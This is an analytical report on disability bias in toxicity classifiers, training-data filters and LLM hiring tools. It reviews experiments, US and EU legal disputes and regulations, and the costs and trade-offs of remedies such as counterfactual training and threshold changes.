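Over-flagging could also hide disabled people from everyone else, and Hutchinson and colleagues argue that the resulting loss of public awareness would influence attitudes. They didn't measure changes in awareness or attitudes, and they cite Scior's 2011 review of research for the link between the two.

Psychologists have studied a similar idea since Gordon Allport argued in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that contact between groups can reduce prejudice, especially if they meet as equals and work towards a common goal. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies, some of them about disabled people, and found that people who had more contact with a group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was modest, at about -0.21, and part of it may arise because less prejudiced people seek more contact.

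Most of this research concerns people who meet, and scrolling past a stranger's post is a much weaker form of contact. The content of the post also matters, since a reader who sees fewer posts linking mental illness to shootings might become less prejudiced. A classifier that hides both insults and friendly self-descriptions could increase or reduce prejudice overall.

The effect of ordinary over-flagging would probably be small for each reader. Suppose a site hides 5% of harmless posts that mention disability, but would hide only 2% of them if they didn't mention it. Someone who would see 100 of these posts a year if the site hid none would see 95 instead of 98, and three missing posts are unlikely to change many minds.

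The loss could matter more if it affected one kind of post. A classifier might hide frank first-hand accounts of psychosis but leave up news reports about violent patients. Readers would then see almost as much about psychosis as before, but mainly from people who hadn't experienced it. A rule that cuts a whole group's audience, like TikTok's in 2019, could also have a far larger effect than a slightly raised toxicity score.

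### Filters on the training data of later models

Classifiers can influence later models even if the public never sees their scores. Developers train LLMs on web pages, and often remove pages that a blocklist or toxicity classifier flags. If the filter removes harmless pages about disability more often than other pages, the next model learns from fewer of them. For example, the filter might remove many first-person accounts of autism but keep medical descriptions of it.

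Early experiments found this kind of damage for other groups. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers removed toxic text from a model's training data and measured how well the model predicted text about different people. Its predictions got worse for every group, but the decline was larger for female actors than for male actors, and larger for marginalised ethnic groups than for European Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that methods for making models less toxic also made them worse at continuing text in African American English, and traced the problem to biased toxicity labels.

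In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 collections of training text and found that most automated filters were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English. They also judged that more than a quarter of the African American texts in one collection could reinforce harmful stereotypes if a model imitated them. Counting the pages that remain would therefore miss part of the problem.

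In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published in June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested whether four training-data filters and three guardrails (models that screen an LLM's prompts and answers) flagged sentences about some groups more than others. They report results for gender and region of origin, but not for disability. They acknowledge that they studied only some identities, and they plan further work on social class, religion and political belief. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), which compared seven filters, also groups people by gender and origin.

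Results for other groups give some reason for concern. Stranisci and colleagues compared filters' decisions on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. A blocklist of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. Two student annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The team chose many of the 500 because the filters disagreed on them, so 88.5% isn't the filters' usual error rate.

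There may also be a connection with disability. One of the four filters, released with a collection of training text called Dolma, was trained on Jigsaw comments. Its developers may have used a different set from the one that Hutchinson and colleagues analysed, but both sets came from online arguments that annotators had labelled for toxicity. Although one example doesn't establish a pattern, this filter flagged a harmless sentence in the audit about how doctors examine warts, and an annotator worried that people with the condition would lose health information.

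An audit of disability could use the same method. Researchers would collect web sentences that mention disabilities, pair each with a version that doesn't, and count how many of each kind a filter removes. To show that the filter makes stereotypes worse, they would have to train two models on the same filtered web pages, restoring the harmless disability text for only one, and compare what each writes about disabled people. Filters also remove slurs and hateful stories, so a model trained on filtered text might be less prejudiced overall.

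### Is there a feedback loop?

In the strongest version of the argument, these routes form a loop. People write stereotyped comments, and annotators who share the stereotypes label them. A classifier learns from the labels and changes what other people read. Those readers then write the comments that train the next classifier. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* argues that bias against a community can affect how annotators view it and so how they label data.

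For the loop to make stereotypes much worse, a large part of the bias would have to return each time. Suppose a classifier starts with a bias of size b, and that each unit of bias in one generation of classifiers adds r units to the next. If r is less than 1, the bias will approach a limit:

eventual bias = b × (1 + r + r² + …) = b ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.1, the bias ends up 11% larger than it started. If r is 0.5, the bias doubles. It grows without limit only if r is 1 or more. Nobody has estimated r for disability. The value is probably small for effects on the public, because people get their ideas about disability from many places besides moderated comments. It could be larger where one model's output goes straight into another's training data.

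A classifier can also preserve an old stereotype without making it worse. Hutchinson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that associations in language can become "petrified" in a model. If a company trains a classifier once and uses it for ten years, it will keep scoring posts according to the comments it was trained on, even if people have stopped linking mental illness with guns. This claim is easier to support than the claim of a feedback loop because it can be true even if the classifier never changes anyone's mind.

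### How to test for a change in public attitudes

To show that a classifier changes attitudes, researchers would need to compare groups of people who differ only in which classifier moderates what they read. A platform could randomly assign some communities to its current classifier and others to a version with less bias about disability. It would have to assign whole communities rather than individual users, because people in the same discussion see each other's posts.

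Researchers would ask members about their beliefs before the trial and again months later, for example what share of people with schizophrenia are violent, or whether they would be comfortable with a deaf manager. They would also record how many posts about disability each member saw and what those posts said. Without that record, they couldn't tell whether a change in beliefs came from seeing more disabled people, less abuse or something else.

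The trial would have to be large. Psychologists often measure an effect as a fraction of the standard deviation, which describes how much people's answers normally vary. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 39,000 for a shift of 0.02. Assigning whole communities would raise both numbers, because members of a community tend to resemble one another.

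Smaller experiments could test single steps. Researchers could give randomly chosen readers the same report on public opinion about wheelchair users, with either biased or corrected sentiment scores, then ask what they think of wheelchair users and what they believe others think. They could also show people LLM answers that contain stereotypes and repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasts. If the biased report didn't change readers' beliefs even right after they read it, the sentiment route would look much less likely.

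## What happens when hiring models see a disability?

Hiring models can rank an applicant lower for mentioning a disability. LLMs did so in two experiments from 2024 and 2025, and in a third they discussed disabled applicants in stereotyped ways. None of the three experiments followed real job applications, so they don't measure how many disabled people have lost interviews this way. Other hiring software may disadvantage disabled applicants who never mention a disability, and two current legal disputes in the United States concern that problem.

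When applicants compete for a few interviews, even a small drop in rank can keep someone from getting one, and that person is unlikely to notice the bias. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of an interview each time she applies for a job, and mentioning her deafness lowers it to 8%. Over 50 applications, she can expect four interviews instead of five. Luck alone typically changes the number by about two, so she couldn't detect the bias from her own results.

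Many applicants don't know that software has assessed them. Experts say this may be one reason there have been so few lawsuits over AI hiring tools, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

### The CV with an extra award

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Every version of the CV it tested was based on that of one researcher, a disabled graduate student in computer science. The control version didn't mention disability. The enhanced versions added four items, which made up less than 7% of the CV: a finalist place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, an appearance on a panel and membership of a student organisation. In each enhanced version, these items named either disability in general or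 one of five particular disabilities.

The job was a real student research position at a large software company, and the student had already passed the recruiter's first screening. The team used the ChatGPT website and adapted their prompts from online recruiting advice. They asked GPT-4 to act as an experienced hiring manager, rank the control CV against an enhanced one, and list each candidate's pros and cons. They ran each comparison ten times. The enhanced CV included everything in the control CV plus four achievements, so a fair ranking would have put it first.

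The table shows how often it came first. The last column gives the results for a version of GPT-4 that the team customised to reduce the bias.

| Disability named in the CV | First with GPT-4 | First with the customised version |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
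| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

If GPT-4 had picked at random, the enhanced CV would have come first 15 times or fewer in only about one of every 15,000 repetitions of the experiment, so GPT-4 clearly penalised these CVs. But every trial used the same person's CV and the same job, so the result can't show how large the penalty would be for a nurse or an accountant. The figures for each disability come from only ten trials, and GPT-4 was somewhat inconsistent. When the team gave it two identical CVs, it ranked one above the other in three of ten trials.

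To check whether GPT-4 penalised the extra items for some reason other than disability, the researchers added awards that had nothing to do with disability, and GPT-4 didn't penalise those. It is harder to separate the effect of disability from that of campaigning. GPT-4's explanations often described the four items as diversity work that might distract the candidate from research. The term "DEI", short for diversity, equity and inclusion, appeared 290 times in explanations about the enhanced CVs, which listed three items of DEI service, and 113 times in those about the control CV, which listed two.

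Some explanations were wrong. One described the candidate's research as narrow and centred on "AI for cerebral palsy", although the team had changed only the four items. Another described the autism CV as showing less leadership experience, although it had one more leadership award than the control. An LLM's explanation may not reveal what produced the ranking, but a recruiter who reads nothing else could still believe it.

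The customised version used the same underlying model, but with written instructions to avoid ableist bias, follow principles of disability justice and support diversity. These instructions more than doubled the number of times the enhanced CV came first. They made a large difference for deafness but none for depression, and the autism CV still lost seven times out of ten. Glazko and colleagues warn against treating the instructions as an adequate solution.

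The experiment also can't show why the rankings improved. The customised version may have weighed the achievements fairly, or it may have favoured any CV that mentioned a disability. Either would put the enhanced CV first. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding disability items to a slightly weaker CV and checking whether it still ranked below the stronger one.

### When only one answer differs

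Many employers ask applicants, on a form separate from their CV, whether they have a disability. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested what LLMs do with the answer.

In each trial, a model had to choose one of three candidates with the same name, gender and race. The prompt described their qualifications, education and experience as similar. One candidate reported a current or past disability, one reported never having had a disability, and one didn't want to answer. The researchers used 320 first names and three wordings of the prompt, and randomized the order of the candidates. They chose 16 occupations, including cashier, software developer and financial manager, from fields that employ similar shares of disabled and non-disabled people.

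All five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability, and none of the occupations had a balanced result. The researchers compared the choices with an equal three-way split, using the chi-squared statistic. In this case it works out as:

χ² = N × (3 × (a² + b² + c²) − 1)

N is the number of choices, and a, b and c are the shares that went to each candidate. The statistic is zero if each candidate wins a third of the time and reaches 2N if one candidate always wins.

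The formula gives a rough idea of how strong the preference was. The paper reports about 102,000 samples, which can't be the total for all five models because their combined statistic is too large. If each model made about 102,000 choices, Qwen2.5-7B chose the candidate without a disability about 85% of the time, GPT-4o mini about 80%, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B about 70%, and Gemma-2-9B between 50% and 65%.

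These percentages overstate how much the answer would matter in most real decisions, because the model had to choose between candidates who differed in nothing else. A model that gave the "no disability" answer less weight than one extra month of experience would still choose the candidate with that answer every time in this experiment. Real applicants are rarely identical, so a bias that works only as a tie-breaker would change few results, mostly among applicants close to the cutoff. Kamruzzaman and Kim didn't test how much better a disabled candidate would have to be to win. In the experiment with the student's CV, however, GPT-4 usually ranked the stronger CV second, which suggests that the bias can sometimes outweigh real achievements.

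The models' explanations again relied on stereotypes. In one, Mistral inferred that a candidate without a disability had built his career without needing accommodations and was probably more confident, though his answer on the form was not evidence of confidence.

Disclosing a disability also changed which race some models favoured. When Kamruzzaman and Kim compared candidates of different races without mentioning disability, Gemma most often chose Hispanic candidates and Llama favoured Asian ones. When all the candidates reported a disability, Gemma most often chose white candidates and Llama favoured Black ones. Disclosure could therefore help or hurt an applicant relative to other disabled applicants, depending on the applicant's race and the employer's software.

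### Whether to disclose

Declining to answer doesn't reliably protect a disabled applicant. Llama and Mistral favored the candidate who declined to answer over the one who reported a disability, but GPT-4o mini did the opposite. To choose the better option, a disabled applicant would need to know which model the employer used, and employers seldom disclose this. The preference for a clear "no" also disadvantages people without disabilities who decline to answer because they consider their health private.

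Declining to answer a question about disability can also reveal information. Suppose 16% of applicants are disabled, half of them decline to answer, and 10% of the other applicants decline too. Almost half of those who decline will then be disabled, three times their share of all applicants. An employer or a model could therefore screen out disabled people fairly effectively by rejecting everyone who didn't answer. Declining protects people well only if many applicants without disabilities also decline.

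Leaving disability off a CV harms candidates more directly. Some members of Glazko's team had been advised to leave out anything that mentioned their disability. GPT-4 would usually have ranked a candidate higher for following that advice, even though it meant hiding a leadership award and a scholarship. People whose best experience comes from disability organisations lose the most. A man who has spent three years running a charity for blind people can either include it and risk a lower ranking or leave an unexplained gap in his career history.

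Some applicants eventually have to disclose a disability because they need an interpreter, more time or an accessible building. Whoever they tell doesn't have to pass that information to the model that ranks applicants. Employers usually say they ask about disability on application forms to support diversity, which they can do without giving each person's answer to an LLM. The results about disclosure on forms therefore apply only to employers that give the answers to a model.

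The experiments are too narrow to support general advice to hide a disability. GPT-4 ranked the CVs about blindness and disability in general first in half of the trials, and an employer may use a different model or none. Some employers also look for disabled candidates. But it isn't irrational for an applicant who reads these studies to leave out an award, so fear of bias can lead people to hide achievements even from employers whose systems would have treated them fairly.

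### Imagined conversations between hiring managers

A third experiment examined what LLMs write about disabled applicants. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) told six models to act as a recruiting tool and present their reasoning as a dialogue between two hiring managers. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers wrote 47 candidate profiles, paired each with two jobs, schoolteacher and software developer, and ran each pairing five times per model, which produced 2,820 conversations.

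Most profiles listed blindness, cerebral palsy or autism, often along with the candidate's gender, nationality or caste. The researchers defined eight harms and used a version of GPT-5 to label the conversations. The table shows how often each harm appeared, averaged over the six models.

| Harm | What it means | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Technoableism | Presenting technology as a way to fix or overcome a disability | 92% |
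| One-size-fits-all ableism | Assuming that everyone with a disability has the same traits or needs | 90% |
| Ability saviorism | Offering help without evidence that the candidate wants it | 90% |
| Anticipated ableism | Raising other people's possible objections, such as parents' doubts about a blind teacher | 82% |
| Infantilization | Doubting the candidate's competence or independence | 71% |
| Superhumanization | Attributing extraordinary abilities to the candidate because of their identity | 66% |
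| Tokenism | Valuing the candidate mainly for helping to meet diversity goals | 65% |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring the candidate for their identity, not their qualifications | 46% |

At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% when the profile listed the candidate's disability as "none" and mentioned no other identity. Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and two other toxicity tools scored none of the conversations above 0.3, the threshold the researchers used. This result resembles the one in *DisaBench*. The imagined managers were polite, so tools that detect rudeness had little to flag.

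The 99.7% figure is less informative than it looks. If each of eight harms appeared independently in half of the conversations, 99.6% would contain at least one. The researchers also counted a harm even if the second manager rejected it. If one manager doubted that a blind man could teach, the conversation would count whether the other manager agreed or objected.

The prompt made it likely that the managers would discuss disability. The model had to write an "elaborate back-and-forth discussion" from only the candidate's identity, name, age and five years of relevant experience. A human writing a long dialogue from so little would probably discuss the disability too. In the experiment with the student's CV, by contrast, the disability items were a small part of a full academic record.

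Some of the labels are also debatable. One example of technoableism is the remark that disabled people can be "just as productive as anyone else" with the right tools. Phutane and colleagues object that this makes a blind candidate's competence depend on technology, but some blind programmers might say that their competence does depend on their screen readers. The three researchers who labelled conversations agreed only weakly at first, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.71 after discussing their differences and labelling two more sets.

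Even so, the prompt and the labels don't fully explain the results. Most of the individual harms were very common, and some of the text was plainly prejudiced. Llama generated a question about how a blind woman would manage a classroom and interact with students. Gemini produced text suggesting that an autistic developer might write "bug-free code", a flattering but unrealistic stereotype. The models could have written about teaching methods or programming languages, but they repeatedly wrote about assumed effects of the disability instead.

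The audit's most striking number, that disabled candidates experienced up to 58 times as much harm, applies only to tokenism. The comparison group was 60 conversations about a candidate with no identity markers. Tokenism can have appeared in at most one of these, because if it had appeared in two, a rate 58 times as high would exceed 100%. The low baseline isn't surprising, since a manager can hardly value someone for representing a group the profile doesn't mention. Four of the other harms, including infantilization and technoableism, were about two and a half to four times as common when the profile included a disability.

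Comparing disabled candidates with different identities is a fairer test for tokenism, because all of their profiles mention at least one group. Tokenism, superhumanization and inspiration porn became 10% to 51% more common on average when the profile also described the candidate as a woman, transgender or Dalit (a group that has long faced severe caste discrimination in India). The increase was only 6% for men and for Brahmins, who have historically had high status. These differences are much smaller than 58 times, but they are better evidence that the models treat some disabled people worse than others.

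In the baseline conversations, some managers said that hiring a candidate without a disability would save the company the cost of accommodations. GPT-4 never mentioned costs in the experiment with the student's CV, although employers often worry about them. The reasons an LLM gives apparently depend a good deal on whether it is writing a list of pros and cons or an imagined private conversation.

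Each conversation ended with an estimate of the candidate's chance of success, but the audit measured the language of the dialogue, so it doesn't show that disabled candidates who received more stereotyped comments were less likely to get the job. A manager might call a blind teacher an inspiration and hire him for that reason, but the teacher's colleagues might value him for the wrong thing.

### How these results compare with human recruiters

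All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and several were small. An employer's current system may do better or worse. None of the studies tested human recruiters on the same applications, so they can't show whether using an LLM makes hiring less fair than it was before.

Human recruiters discriminate too. Glazko and colleagues cite field experiments in which researchers sent employers invented applications and found that disabled applicants got fewer responses. A slightly biased model could be better than a strongly biased recruiter. But an applicant rejected by one recruiter may be accepted by another, and this is less likely if many companies use the same model.

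### Screening people out without a mention

The three studies gave models explicit information about disability. A hiring test can disadvantage disabled people even without that information if it measures something that a disability affects but the job doesn't require.

On October 6, 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions (ACLU, 2026). The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles tests clinicians use to diagnose autism, and may therefore screen out autistic people who could do the job well.

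An autistic accountant could get a low score on such a test without telling the employer they are autistic. Removing every mention of disability from the application would not change the score. A perturbation test would also miss the problem because there is no disability term to replace. Investigators would have to compare the scores of autistic and non-autistic applicants, then check whether the scores predict how well people do the job.

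The answer could depend on the job. Reading faces may matter for a counsellor, but it is hard to see why it would for most accountants. The complaint is an accusation, and it doesn't show how many autistic applicants have failed the test. The ACLU itself writes that the test "may" exclude qualified people.

Not every hiring test has this effect. Glazko and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Kassir and others of models that scored about 400,000 people on an interactive hiring assessment and that developers had designed to avoid unequal results. The study compared candidates who used accommodations for colour-blindness, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with those who didn't, and found that the developers' methods were effective. This evidence from a system in real use is encouraging, but it covers only three conditions and only people who asked for accommodations.

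The two kinds of bias make it harder to decide whether to disclose a disability. An autistic applicant who says nothing avoids a penalty for mentioning autism but has to take the emotion test like everyone else. To ask for an alternative, the applicant has to explain why the test is a problem, which usually means disclosing a disability.

### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its tools and got none of them, HR Dive reports. Rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a computer had made the decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin writes that he claims discrimination based on race, age and disability.

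Workday argued that it wasn't responsible because its customers do the hiring. In 2024, Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, it was plausible that employers had delegated to the software the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it, and his claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) went ahead after she ruled on the amended version. A second plaintiff, Jill Hughes, later brought a disability claim based on having asthma and having survived cancer. Earlier in 2026, Lin dismissed an individual plaintiff's disability claim and set a deadline of March 27 for an amended complaint, HR Dive reported. On June 22, she let Hughes's amended claim go ahead.

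Hughes's new argument is about proxies, meaning facts that tend to accompany a disability. She alleges that hiring algorithms can detect medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". An eight-month gap in someone's employment history, for example, might reflect chemotherapy. If a model has learned that people with gaps are less likely to get hired, it could rank that person lower even though the application never mentions cancer.

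Researchers could test for a penalty on employment gaps by submitting otherwise identical CVs with and without a gap, which would be easier than measuring the effect of an emotion test. But a lower score for the CV with the gap wouldn't be enough to show disability discrimination, because people also take time off to raise children, study or look for work. Researchers would also need to know whether the penalty falls mainly on people who have been ill and whether a gap helps predict how well they can do the job.

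Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin decided in June that the new allegations were within the scope of the changes she had already permitted. She didn't decide whether they were true. In the same ruling, she let claims under California law continue, but those concern race, sex and age, so the disability claims depend on the federal ADA.

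Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at protected traits such as disability. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't fully answer the allegation about proxies. Employers normally consider employment history, which can also reflect an illness. The court will need evidence of what the software did with that history.

### What the law requires

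The ADA, which covers private employers with at least 15 employees, prohibits discrimination against qualified disabled applicants. It also prohibits using tests and selection criteria that screen out disabled people, unless the tests or criteria are related to the job and necessary for the business. Employers have to provide reasonable accommodations both during the application process and at work. The law applies both to a model that lowers a CV's rank for mentioning deafness and to a test that autistic people tend to fail.

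Employers may not ask about disabilities or require medical examinations before making a conditional job offer, although they may ask whether an applicant can perform particular tasks. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act has a similar rule. The ACLU argues that Emotify violates this rule because the test is so similar to a diagnostic tool that it is likely to reveal a disability, whatever the employer meant to measure. If the Civil Rights Department agrees, an employer could be at fault for giving the test, even to applicants who pass it.

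Some states have added rules for automated tools. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 clarify that the state's discrimination law applies to these tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to notify applicants when they use it in hiring. The notice gives rejected applicants a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove bias.

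The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for bias and allow for human oversight, and employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. An EU directive adopted in 2000 already prohibits direct and indirect disability discrimination in recruitment.

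Most of these laws are hard to enforce because an applicant has to suspect discrimination before complaining about it. Mandatory audits could find a bias that no single applicant can see, but only if they test for it. New York City requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. The audits have to compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but they don't have to compare them by disability.

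## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Retraining can nearly stop a classifier from scoring a harmless sentence differently because it names a group, but the methods that do this best also make the classifier miss more abuse. The experiments mostly concerned race, religion, gender and sexuality, so nobody knows how well the methods work for disability. Other remedies change the text the classifier receives, what a site does with the score, or the rules the company has to follow. Disabled people would bear some of the drawbacks of these remedies.

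### Adding harmless examples

Perspective gave "I am a deaf person" a toxicity score of 0.44 and "I am a tall person" a score of 0.03. The simplest remedy is to add sentences like the first one to the training data with the label "not toxic". The word "deaf" is then less strongly associated with toxicity in the data, so training lowers its weight.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw tried adding harmless examples to a training set of about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The team needed to add only 4,620 harmless sentences from Wikipedia articles so that texts containing words like this were toxic no more often than texts in general.

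The false-alarm rate then varied 29% less across words for different groups, and the rate of missed abuse varied 16% less. The model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones almost as well as before. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia sentences instead didn't help, so the choice of examples mattered.

The same rule gives a rough number for disability. If *n* training texts mention a disability, *t* of them are toxic, and *p* is the toxic share of the whole collection, then:

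examples to add = t ÷ p − n

In the Jigsaw comments that Hutchinson's team studied, 1,030 of the 4,889 that mention mental illness (21%) were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Adding about 8,000 harmless comments that mention mental illness would lower that rate to 8%.

Finding 8,000 harmless sentences about mental illness would be easy, but finding ones that resemble the forum posts a classifier has to handle would be harder. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain anything like "My depression is bad this week". An article may also describe autism as a "deficit" without being rude, and adding it as a harmless example could make the classifier even less likely to detect that kind of ableism.

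Jigsaw used the method in a later version of Perspective. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that this version was less biased about words such as "gay" and "transgender", but that some bias remained. The first disability scores for Perspective came out the same year, so reducing bias for some groups probably hadn't fixed the model for disabled people.

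### Training on pairs of sentences

A stronger method uses both sentences at once. During training, the model scores "I am a deaf person" and "I am a tall person", and the procedure adds a penalty if the results differ:

training loss = ordinary error + λ × |g(deaf sentence) − g(tall sentence)|

Here *g* is the model's total before conversion to a score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the usual conversion, scores of 0.44 and 0.03 come from totals about 3.2 apart. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so it pushes the two totals closer together.

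*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) compared this penalty with two simpler methods. One adds a copy of each training comment with a different group's name and the same label. The other replaces the group's name with a general marker. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores.

| Sentence | Ordinary training | Swapped copies added | Difference penalised | Group hidden |
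|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| "Some people are Muslim" | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.61 |

The penalty nearly removed the differences with little loss of overall accuracy. But it worked well only for the words that Garg and colleagues used in training. For other group words, the average gap on harmless comments fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. A developer who trained a model on pairs with "deaf" and "blind" might therefore do little for people who write "autistic" or "long Covid".

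The model also missed more abuse. Among toxic comments that named a group, it missed 83 that the ordinary model had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary model had missed. Of those 83, 27 were attacks because of the particular group they named. Many attacks involving disability also depend on the group named. "What are you, blind?" is usually an insult, while "What are you, tall?" is only odd, so forcing a model to score them alike makes it worse at detecting abuse.

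A more recent experiment on Dutch found the same trade-off. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, trained a model on posts with swapped group names, then tested it on short phrases such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a group. The average difference between groups fell from 0.36 to about 0.01 or less on harmless phrases, but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic ones. The model caught about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%, although a larger share of its flags were correct.

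Some of the swaps also produced nonsense. One turned a sentence about speaking Dutch into one about speaking "Latina". A program that swapped disability words could also garble phrases like "blind date" or "the talks fell on deaf ears", so someone has to check the pairs.

Neither method has a clear result for disability. Dixon and colleagues tested about 50 words, including "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed", and Garg's team reused the list, but the summary figures combine the results for all the words. Bauer's team used no disability terms.

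Pairs of plain sentences may also matter less for newer models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested LLMs that detect hate speech. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the test compared sentences that differed only in the group mentioned, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. The gaps between groups in how much hate was missed mostly remained. If the same is true of disability, developers now need examples of disabled people calling themselves "crips", and of abuse without slurs, more than they need thousands of sentences like "I am a deaf person".

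### When fairer training makes the worst errors worse

Without changing the training texts, developers can also give more weight to the rare ones, such as harmless comments about a small group. Surana (2026) tested this on Jigsaw's comments in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*. The classifier rated a toxic comment that named no group as more toxic than a harmless comment about white people 78% of the time before the change and 88% afterwards. But it rated a toxic comment about white people as more toxic than a harmless comment that named no group only 83% of the time, down from 95%.

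The new model also gave between 5% and 11% of harmless comments about white, Muslim or gay people a score above 0.9, compared with 0.5% or less before. A site that automatically removes only comments above 0.9 would delete more harmless comments after adopting the apparently fairer model. Surana reports no results for disability, and some of the groups had fewer than 150 test comments, but the finding is a good reason to check any retrained model at the threshold the site will use.

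A company using an LLM can try giving it written instructions instead of retraining it. In Glazko's hiring experiment, instructions about disability justice improved the rankings at almost no cost. But even with those instructions, the model's output still sometimes suggested that a focus on disability justice might mean less experience in other research.

### Hiding the disability

Removing words like "deaf" from a text before a model receives it means the model can't penalise them. This remedy makes most sense for ranking, where the disability is usually irrelevant to the decision. An employer's software could change "Deaf Leadership Award" to "Leadership Award" before an LLM ranks the CVs, so the applicant would keep the credit for the award. Applicants who make the change themselves take a greater risk, because an employer might see it as falsifying a CV. The shorter name could also make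 the award look more competitive than it was.

A CV with its disability-related words hidden may still contain clues, such as a school for blind children, a sign language course or a long gap in employment. Glazko's team cites research in which models inferred personal characteristics that the CVs didn't state. Software that deletes every reference to disability could also delete a request for an interpreter at the interview, unless applicants send such requests separately to a person.

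In content moderation, hiding which group a sentence mentions can make the scores equally bad for every group. In Garg's experiment, this lowered the toxicity score for "Some people are gay" to 0.61 but raised the score for "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.61. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag both sentences.

Hiding disability words from the classifier can also hide abuse. One of the toxic statements in Hu's test was that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Without the word "disabled", it reads as an odd opinion about education. Replacing the word with a general marker would still show that the writer wants to exclude a group, but the model could no longer tell a slur from a respectful name for the same people. Neither method would change "Life is not worth living if you can't walk", which contains no disability word.

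### Changing what the score does

A site can reduce over-flagging today by raising its threshold, but this leaves more abuse up. It could raise the threshold only for comments that mention disability, but those comments include much of the abuse aimed at disabled people. Surana tried to choose a separate threshold for each group and found that it barely helped. The extra error rate fell from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points for comments about white people and rose from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments about Muslims. The model had given a few harmless comments such high scores that no threshold could separate them from abuse.

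Choosing a different model may help more than adjusting the threshold, but the choice depends on how much worse it is to miss abuse than to flag a harmless comment. Hu combines the two errors in one formula:

average cost = (1 − a) × false-alarm rate + a × m × miss rate

Which model is better depends on how bad it is to miss an abusive comment compared with flagging a harmless one. If one comment in 20 is abusive and the two errors are equally bad, OLMo, the small model that rarely flags anything, has a weighted error of 0.12. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model that flagged 19% of benign items and missed 9% of harmful ones, has a weighted error of 0.18. If missing abuse is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo's weighted error rises to 0.36 and Qwen's only to 0.22, which makes Qwen the better choice.

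The value of *m* is a judgment that experiments on the models can't settle. A disabled creator who gets threats every day might choose a high value, while someone who keeps losing posts about her own illness might choose a low one. A company implicitly chooses a value when it picks a model, even if it consults neither of them.

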